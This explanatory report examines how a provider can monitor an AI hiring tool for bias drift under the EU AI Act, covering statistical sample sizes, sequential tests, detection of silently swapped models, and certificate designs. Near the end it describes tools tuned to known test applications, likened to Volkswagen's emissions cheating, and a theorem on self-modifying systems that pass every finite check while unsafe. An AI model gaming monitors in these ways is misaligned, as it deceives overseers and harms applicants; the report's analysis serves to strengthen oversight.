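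The duty's start date is slightly unclear. The 2026 regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. The start date probably makes little practical difference for now, because the requirements that a provider would monitor against don't apply yet.

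### How many applicants a monitor needs

Suppose that the tool advanced 34% of women in one period and the provider wants to know whether the rate has since fallen to 31%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has fallen. For two periods of equal size, the standard formula gives the number of women needed in each:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.34\times0.66 + 0.31\times0.69\,]}{(0.34-0.31)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4383}{0.0009} \approx 3{,}800.$$

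The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The term in brackets measures how much selection rates vary by chance. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, large changes can be detected with far smaller samples. Detecting a fall from 34% to 24% requires only about 320 women per period.

If forty employers together send the tool 10,000 applications a month, half of them from women, the provider has enough data within a month. But each employer's copy has its own memory and receives only about 125 applications from women a month. Collecting 3,800 would take two and a half years, by which time the copy would have changed many times.

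A fall in the women's rate is also ambiguous, because an employer with fewer vacancies may advance fewer people of both sexes. The provider can track the impact ratio instead, but chance variation in the men's rate then adds to the uncertainty. If the men's rate stays at 40%, detecting the same change in the ratio requires about 6,600 women and 6,600 men per period.

The size of the original audit limits how reliably a provider can detect later changes, however much new data it collects. If the March audit covered 1,000 women, of whom 340 advanced, the true rate could plausibly have been between 31% and 37%. Even with unlimited data from November, the provider would have only about a 52% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 31%. An audit may therefore include enough people to certify a tool but too few to provide a baseline for detecting such changes.

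Fixed test applications reduce the problem considerably, because the provider compares the tool's decisions on the same applications before and after. Differences between applicants then cancel out. If a share $d$ of the decisions differ and the selection rate has changed by $\delta$ overall, the number of test applications needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose that a new version rejects 4% of all the women after the old one advanced them, and advances 1% after the old one rejected them. Then $d$ is 0.05, $\delta$ is 0.03, and about 430 applications are enough. If a further 3% of decisions flip at random between runs, the number rises to about 690. The provider could feasibly test all forty copies this way. However, the result holds only for the test applications, which may not resemble those submitted in November.

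### Looking every month

Each time a monitor tests the data, it may raise a false alarm. If the provider runs an independent test at the 5% level every month and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. With forty copies, it would run 480 tests a year and could expect about 24 false alarms. Staff who investigate two false alarms a month will probably start to ignore alarms.

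The simplest correction divides the 5% among the twelve tests, so each uses a level of about 0.4%. This keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5% but raises the number of women needed per period from 3,800 to about 6,700.

Sequential tests use the data more efficiently. Abraham Wald developed them during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies, and they let an inspector check the results after every item. For the hiring tool, the provider starts with a score of 1. Each time the tool advances a woman, the provider multiplies the score by 0.31/0.34, or about 0.91, because advancing is less likely at the lower rate. Each time the tool rejects a woman, the provider multiplies the score by 0.69/0.66, or about 1.05. The provider raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

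If the true rate is still 34%, the score stays the same on average from one applicant to the next. A result Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the provider watches. If the rate is 31% from the start, the alarm comes after about 1,500 women on average. That is well below 3,800, partly because this version assumes the 34% is known exactly and tests only for a fall.

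The test is slow to detect a fall that comes late. After 5,000 women at the old rate, the score will typically have shrunk to about 1/30,000, and it would take roughly 6,500 more women to bring it up to 20. The usual remedy, CUSUM, resets the score to 1 whenever it drops below 1. A false alarm will then happen eventually, so the provider raises the threshold to make false alarms rare.

### Silent changes in rented models

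The provider can also check directly whether its supplier is still serving the same model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected answers from a commercial service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their best test compared the answers as strings of characters. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical alteration, such as compression, about 77% of the time.

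They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven returned answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. A company may compress a model to save money or use different default settings, so these differences don't show cheating. But a customer who relied on the model's name to predict its behavior would have been wrong for about a third of the services.

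The method needs a trusted copy, which exists only for models with public weights. For other models, a customer can compare today's answers with its own saved ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues did this by requesting a single token and recording the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible choices. This could detect one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many suppliers don't reveal these probabilities. Will Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that tests based on text alone can miss subtle substitutions, for instance when a supplier sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

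These tests are useful as triggers, but they don't show whether a change matters. A one-step difference in the weights might leave every ranking unchanged. A recruiter's notes can also change the rankings even if the model stays the same.

### What an alarm should lead to

Brecker and colleagues concluded from their interviews that desired and undesired behaviour are hard to tell apart when a system changes. A correction that raises the women's selection rate would set off a two-sided alarm just as a new bias would. Someone therefore has to find the cause of the alarm, and combining live data with the fixed test applications makes this easier.

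| Fixed test applications | Live selection rates | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decisions | Changed | Different applicants, or a fault that the tests don't reach | Compare recent applicants with earlier ones; add new tests |
| Different decisions | Same | The tool has changed, but the effects cancel out or rarely arise in use | Check the version identifiers and each group's results |
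| Different decisions | Changed | The tool has changed | Restore the last good snapshot, then investigate |

The provider should write down these responses beforehand and name the person who can suspend the tool. Otherwise the decision falls to people who have a commercial reason to wait for another month of data. Zheng and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement from control engineering, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects that the more capable one is leaving its safe limits. Hiring has no verified controller. The closest equivalent is for recruiters to read the applications themselves until the provider fixes the tool, which is slow but possible for a few weeks.

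If the investigation of an alarm finds that the tool has been discriminating unlawfully, the provider has to report it as well as correct the tool. Recital 155 includes breaches of fundamental-rights law among reportable serious incidents.

### Certificates that lapse, renew or end early

Monitoring results have limited force if the certificate stays valid regardless of them. A fixed expiry date is the easiest design to administer, but it fits badly with frequent change. Suppose that a supplier replaces a model at random moments, once a year on average, and that the provider reassesses its system only when the certificate expires. A certificate with a term of $T$ years then describes a model no longer in use for this share of its term, on average:

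$$1 - \frac{1-e^{-T}}{T}.$$

This figure is 75% for the four-year term that the AI Act allows for biometric systems, 37% for a one-year term and 12% for a three-month term. Short terms help a great deal, but three-month terms would require sixteen assessments over four years instead of one. These would cost far more, and most of them might find nothing new.

Requiring renewal after a change puts the effort where it is more likely to be needed. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification and American practice for medical devices both work this way. However, this approach works only if somebody recognises the change.

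Under a revocable certificate, an authority can end permission at any time. The AI Act already provides for this where a notified body is involved. According to the European Commission, if a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by the body's deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. But notified bodies lack a flow of evidence from which they could tell when to check a system. The hiring tool has no such certificate, so an authority would have to act against the provider directly.

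*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a more ambitious version. An authority would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approve it only if every score reached a threshold for that country and field. A hospital or an insurer could then check a signed digital certificate, much as a browser checks a website's. The certificate would carry an expiry date and a revocation status, and the authority could suspend it after a serious incident or if the model drifted.

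Scoring a deployment instead of a model is sensible, because the same model may be acceptable for drafting job advertisements and unacceptable for rejecting applicants. The paper, however, defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm but requires it to be at least as high as the threshold, so higher scores must be meant to indicate lower risk. More seriously, the certificate contains no digital fingerprint of the running system. It contains only a fingerprint of the evidence, which would reveal any later change to the test results. If the supplier replaced the model, the certificate would still pass every check until somebody noticed and revoked it.

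Browsers have often failed to check whether a website's certificate had been revoked, and in 2025 the industry body that sets the rules for these certificates voted to shorten their maximum term in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. That industry has automatic checks and only a single technical question to settle, and it still chose shorter terms, so a scheme for AI should probably not rely on revocation alone.

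Under Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA), a certificate remains valid only while measurements of the running system stay within set limits. The method grew out of work by Dorian Knoblauch and Jürgen Großmann at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. The assessor first translates each requirement into a measure with a limit. Software then collects the measurements as the system runs and compares them with the limits. For the hiring tool, "no unjustified bias" might become an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the fixed test applications, measured weekly. An assessor would have to approve that translation, and this step would require much of the judgement in the scheme, since a poor measure would keep the certificate valid while the tool got worse.

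| Design | What ends or renews the certificate | What it tends to miss | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date | Changes before the date | In use for New York's audits and for many regulated products |
| Renewal after a change | A change that the provider recognises as significant | Gradual or unannounced changes | In use for American medical devices; not yet for hiring tools in the EU |
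| Revocable authorisation | A decision by an authority | Faults that nobody reports | In use for websites; Saparning's version for AI is only a specification |
| Continuous certificate (CABCA) | A measurement outside its limit | Properties without a good measure | A proposed method, with no equivalent among the AI Act's certificates |

Brecker and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is necessary but possible only to a limited extent. This is informed opinion, because they did not build or test a scheme of their own and only four of their 26 experts were assessors, but the practical obstacles support it. The designs also work better together, since a one-year term, earlier renewal if the model changes and suspension after a confirmed alarm would cover most of one another's gaps.

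### Missing outcomes and missing groups

Selection rates are available immediately, but accuracy is much harder to monitor because outcomes arrive late and only for the people hired. If the tool wrongly rejects good career-changers, the error won't show up in later data. The employer could interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants, which would take some of the recruiters' time but provide the only direct evidence of wrongful rejections.

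The monitor may also lack data on applicants' group membership. If 40% of women decline to state their sex, the provider needs about 6,300 female applicants to get 3,800 it can count, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Under European law, sex is not among the "special categories" of personal data, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. Ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories, and processing them requires a specific legal basis.

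The exception for bias detection that the 2026 regulation widened, now in Article 4a of the AI Act, provides one. It has applied since July 2026, well before the high-risk duties, so that providers can prepare. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may use it only where the possible bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Every company that relies on it must meet all of these conditions:

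- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
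- its records explain why it needed the data.

Europe's data protection bodies asked legislators to keep the exception strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to a National Law Review report on their joint opinion in January 2026. The final text does this, but several of its conditions suit a single audit better than permanent monitoring. The ban on sharing appears to prevent forty employers from sending applicants' ethnicity to the provider, even though none of them has enough applicants for a reliable test alone. Each employer could instead send totals, such as the number of applicants and selections in each group, as long as the groups were large enough that no individual could be identified.

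Under the condition on synthetic data, better invented test applications also weaken the provider's case for processing real applicants' ethnicity. The provider could reply that invented applications show how the tool responds to a changed name or school, but not how it treats actual applicants. That seems right, and the provider should record this reasoning before an authority asks for it. Article 4a also states that it does not require deployers to look for bias, so an employer that doesn't want to know about bias can choose not to collect the data.

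### Who runs the monitor

The logs needed for monitoring record applicants' careers and recruiters' habits, so keeping them permanently is a privacy risk. Test applications reduce that risk because they don't describe real people. For live data, the provider can often keep daily totals for each version and delete the individual entries after a fixed period, but this makes later investigation harder because totals don't show why one applicant ranked fortieth. Article 72 protects secrecy by exempting the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities from the monitoring requirement, so the provider of a police system may know less about its performance than the provider of a hiring tool.

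The monitored company also usually runs the monitor. It chooses the test applications and the thresholds, and it can decide that an alarm was false. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that internal teams have the deepest access, while outside researchers can only send inputs and read outputs, and that users sometimes see failures that no controlled test reveals. They mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of manipulated testing. Volkswagen's cars detected the official test and ran more cleanly during it. A provider that knows the test applications could tune its tool to them without needing to detect the test.

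An outside party can limit this without taking over the monitoring. A notified body or a group of employers could submit secret test applications through ordinary accounts, so that the tool would be less likely to recognise them. The provider could lodge a digital fingerprint of its monitoring plan with an authority at the start, which would reveal any later change to the thresholds. The 2026 regulation also gives public bodies that enforce equality law the right to obtain monitoring records through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. The AI Office can order a company to retain data, but only for systems the Office supervises. These would not include a hiring tool built on another company's model, so a national authority would have to use its own powers to prevent the logs from being lost.

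### What finite testing cannot rule out

Even an honest monitor with plenty of data has a logical limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves this limit for systems that can compute anything a computer can and can rewrite themselves without restriction. The paper represents a system as program number $x$, and self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that turns it into the next program, $\Phi(x)$. It counts a system as safe only if the system behaves properly on every possible input.

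The proof builds on Rice's theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to the property of staying safe after the next modification, so no algorithm can always tell from a system's current safety whether its next version will be safe. Lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. A more capable supervisor does not help, because it would need the same kind of verification.

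The paper then turns to practical checks, which examine a limited number of inputs for a limited time. It proves that for any such check that does not reject correct evidence, some sequence of versions passes at every stage and is unsafe throughout. Suppose the hiring tool's monitor tests 2,000 applications each month. For any 2,000 applications, some possible program ranks those properly and rejects everyone else. If the tool became such a program and adapted to the new list each month, it would pass every test while treating nearly every real applicant unfairly.

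The theorem proves that such a sequence exists, but not that any real tool is likely to follow it. A tool could do so by accident only if its changes kept matching the monitor's choice of tests, which is extremely unlikely when an auditor draws fresh applications at random and keeps them secret. The theorem also concerns certainty about every input, whereas an impact ratio is an average over applicants and can be estimated from a sample. According to the paper, practical safeguards give up the system's freedom to change, as locking a tool does, the speed of verification, or the exactness of the guarantee, as monitoring does.

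The more tests the provider runs, the less exactness it gives up. If it checks 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no serious fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would have produced a fault at least 95% of the time. At 10,000 applications a month, that still allows for up to ten mistreated applicants a month. The result also covers only the version tested and people like those in the sample. An authority might accept this for a hiring tool that lets applicants appeal. For a system in which one failure could kill many people, it might want the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, which would take three million tests of every new version without a failure. Restricting what the system can change would probably cost less than that much testing.
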